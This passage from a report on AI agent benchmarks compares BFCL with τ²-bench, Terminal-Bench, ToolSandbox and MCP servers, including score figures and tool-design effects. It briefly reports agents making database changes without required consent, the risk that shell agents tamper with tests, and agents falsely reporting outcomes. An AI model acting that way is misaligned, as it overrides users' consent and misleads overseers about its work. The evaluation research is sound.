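None of these comparisons involved real customers, and τ²-bench scores also depend partly on how the test is run. The developers of xLAM-2 ran GPT-4o five times on the τ-bench retail tasks, and its scores ranged from 57.4% to 65.2%. When they had the simulated customer write four possible replies at each turn and choose the best, GPT-4o's average rose from 62.8% to 67.0%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes using a corrected version of the airline tasks, because some of the reference answers were wrong, and giving the simulated customer an extra instruction to stop it from ending conversations incorrectly.

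Real customers can also be wrong about what they need. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading user suggestions to τ²-bench. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 88.6% to 79.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85.1% to 58.8%, which widened the gap between them from 3.5 points to about 20. The original τ²-bench didn't reveal a gap this large, so BFCL, which uses fixed messages instead of a simulated customer, is unlikely to reveal it either.

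The τ²-bench grader also leaves some of the agent's conduct unchecked, as BFCL's does in the incomplete turns. The policy requires the agent to get explicit consent before every change to the database, but the score doesn't depend on whether it does. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge from the preceding dialogue whether the agent had consent for each change in the retail tasks. GPT-5 had obtained it for 99.4% of its changes and Qwen3-14B for 34.2%. About half of Qwen3-14B's changes were in conversations that passed, so those conversations must have included many changes made without consent.

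### Calling BFCL's functions through a shell

An agent in a command line writes commands and code, whereas BFCL normally requires structured calls. Patel and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by giving 14 models the same 309 single-turn BFCL tasks in two ways. In the first, the model made ordinary JSON calls. In the second, its only tool ran shell commands, and the model used it to run a short Python script that imported the task's functions, called them and printed the results.

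Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with the script as with JSON calls, gaining about 4 points on average. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most, 10.6 points each. The three models that did worse, all older OpenAI models, lost between 19.7 and 26.9 points. They did worse because they wrote the two characters `\n` instead of a line break in scripts of more than one line, so Python rejected the scripts. Across all 14 models, the average score was 78.6% with JSON calls and 77.0% with scripts.

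The researchers also tested a third method, in which the model had to find the function descriptions in files, but only on a separate set of 31 tasks. When they increased the number of available functions to 128, accuracy fell by 32 points on average with this method and by 2.3 points with JSON calls, but rose by 5.5 points with scripts. This small test may be the most relevant part of the study for command-line work, because finding the right tool among many files is closer to what an agent does on a real computer.

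The main experiment provides little evidence about file-system work, even though it uses a shell, because its functions are stubs that only return the arguments they receive. In a side test on chains of calls, one task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The stub couldn't return a circumference, so the model's script calculated it directly and passed it to the second function. A model can't do the same with files, because it can't know what `ls` or `grep` will return until it has run the command. Much of the difficulty in BFCL's file-system tasks comes from using those results.

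### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a real shell. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks that people wrote and checked, in areas such as software engineering, security, system administration and data science. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system), tests and a working solution. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the benchmark's own agent program, Terminus 2, which sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout the task.

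Compiling code is one kind of job in the benchmark. An agent told to build a working program from a folder of source code might read the build instructions, start the compiler, find that a library is missing, install it, discover that the version is wrong and try again. The next table compares this illustration with the BFCL task worked through earlier, in which the user moves, searches, sorts and compares two reports.

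| | BFCL's `multi_turn_base_0` | A compiling job in Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Four messages, each naming a small operation | One instruction that states the goal |
| What the agent can use | Functions that imitate a few commands | Any program in the container, and any it can install |
| Likely obstacle | Being in the wrong directory | A missing library or a failed build |
| Grading | Compares data and results with the reference solution after each turn | Tests the finished program |
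| An unexpected route to the goal | Can fail | Passes if the tests pass |

BFCL's simulation leaves out pipes, permissions, processes and most of the other features that make a shell powerful, so it can't include a job like the one on the right. Terminal-Bench, however, doesn't test whether an agent can handle a series of related requests from a user.

The best agents now solve most of the older tasks. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.27%. Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol led Terminal-Bench's launch results with 34.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0, so a model that solves most of the older tasks can still fail most of the harder ones. Version 4.0 has since removed tasks that had become too easy and fixed 19 others.

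Five models appear both in Patel and colleagues' BFCL experiment and in the launch results for Terminal-Bench 3.0:

| Model | BFCL tasks, JSON calls | BFCL tasks, script in a shell | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | 14.3% |

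The model with the lowest BFCL score for JSON calls did best in the real shell. The rank correlation between BFCL and Terminal-Bench scores is −0.3 for JSON calls and 0.1 for scripts. Five models are too few to establish that there is no relationship, and the script scores are too close together to rank reliably. But nothing in the table supports choosing a command-line agent by its single-turn BFCL score.

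The evidence is even thinner for the multi-turn tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.1 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 69.4% to 41.1%. But on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, with 74.4% or 66.3%, depending on the agent program, compared with 58.7% for GLM 5.1.

That 8-point gap is the largest on the leaderboard between two agent programs running the same model. For the other five models tested with two programs, the gaps range from 0.4 to 5.2 points. The largest of these was for GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% with Terminus 2. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with Google's own program than with Terminus 2, so a developer's own program isn't always the best choice.

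Terminal-Bench has also had faulty tasks. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89, and Claude Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. An agent that can run anything in a real shell may also be able to tamper with the tests, a problem that BFCL's functions avoid. Terminal-Bench 3.0 therefore runs its tests in a separate container.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine jobs. Someone who wants an agent to tidy folders and rename reports may learn little from a test about compilers. BFCL's requests may be closer to their needs, though its tools may not be.

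### Services that change, and services that are live

ToolSandbox is closer to BFCL than Terminal-Bench is. It also simulates services whose data change as the agent works, but it adds a simulated user who responds to the agent. Its grader looks for milestones along the way as well as the final result, and it can fail an agent for causing something the task prohibits. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, ran three models on 200 tasks from each benchmark. With a plain agent program, the models came out in the same order on both:

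| Model | BFCL multi-turn | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 49% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 27% | 38% |

So BFCL can separate models of clearly different strength, at least for a similar benchmark. Improvements to the agent program carried over much less well. When Llama-4 Maverick had to write a plan and then follow it, its BFCL score rose from 27% to 74%, but its score on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, stayed at 18%. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a plan made in advance suits BFCL's fixed requests but goes out of date when a user responds and the situation changes.

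The researchers also checked whether each call could be carried out when the agent made it. With the plan, 138 of Llama-4 Maverick's 148 BFCL successes came after at least one invalid call, though the exact proportion may depend on how their program counts calls. BFCL's score doesn't distinguish these successes from the other 10. An invalid call has no penalty in the simulation, but a real service might charge for it, lock the account or pass the problem to a human. With the plain program, GPT-5.4 made an invalid call in 61 BFCL conversations and passed none of them, but with a plan it passed 88% of such conversations.

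MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench move further from simulation by connecting agents to collections of servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. The agent has to find the right tools among many and combine results from several servers, whereas in BFCL the agent receives only the functions of the services involved in the conversation. The MCP setup is much closer to how a company would connect an agent to its calendar, documents and customer records.

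Results on LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas are hard to repeat exactly, because a language model grades both and live services can change between runs. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, LiveMCPBench scores for the same model had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two models each vary this much and are run once, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 15 points (1.96 × 5.4 × √2). Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 25 runs of each model. MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, so an agent may get credit for facts it already knew, as can happen in BFCL's web-search tasks.

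### When the tool's design causes the failure

Some failures depend on the tool as much as on the model. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives the example of a server that carries out a request but whose reply gets lost, so the agent receives only a timeout. Trying again may pay a bill twice, but not trying again leaves the bill unpaid if the first request never arrived. Even a better model can't reliably make the right choice, because both cases produce the same timeout.

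Wang tested the effect of tool design by changing the interface while keeping the task, model and failure the same. One protection is to make repeated requests harmless, for instance by giving each payment a number so that the server ignores a second copy. Across three model families, interfaces with this kind of protection reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Letting the agent check the result reduced false reports of the outcome by 27.8 points. Wang caused the failures deliberately, so these figures measure how much the protections help after a failure, but not how often failures happen.

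BFCL's simulated services answer every call immediately, either with a result or with an error that means the call failed. The multi-turn tasks therefore don't test what a model does when it doesn't know whether its last action worked. With a badly designed payment system, the leaderboard's top model could repeat a payment that had already gone through, while a weaker model with better tools would avoid the duplicate.

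### What component tests are good for

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, finds substantial, credible progress in single-turn tool selection but concludes that competence at individual skills doesn't reliably add up to success on whole tasks. Most tool use requires choosing and writing calls correctly, but an agent also has to plan, interpret results and know when to stop.

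The best defence of BFCL is that it tests some of these skills separately. When an agent fails a long job, the score doesn't show whether it misunderstood the customer, chose the wrong function or wrote a number as text. A single-turn BFCL failure has few possible causes, and anyone can identify the cause by looking at the call.

Patel and colleagues' experiment shows how useful a narrow test can be. The faulty line breaks in the older OpenAI models were easy to identify because the tasks required little else. In a long job, a model might read the error message, rewrite the script on one line and succeed, and the only sign of the fault would be a slower run. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests that required many separate calls at once. It made every call when there were up to 70, but got only 75% of the requests right at 72 calls and none at 100. GPT-5.6-Sol still made every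 call at 100. BFCL's standard tasks require far fewer calls, but this is the same kind of test, and a company that sends hundreds of requests at a time would want to know the result before choosing a model.

Component tests also take little time and money to run. A single-turn task needs one output from the model and no simulated customer. In Vals AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the top four models took 4.5 to 8.5 minutes per task, used more than 250,000 tokens and cost $0.50 to $3.07. A developer can run hundreds of single-turn BFCL tasks after every change to a model, prompt or server, and use the slower tests less often.

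The two kinds of test are most informative together. xLAM-2-8b scored 71.8% on BFCL, so an inability to use tools is unlikely to explain its 5.3% on the retail test. Whoever ran the retail test has reason to check the connection between the model and the shop before blaming the model.
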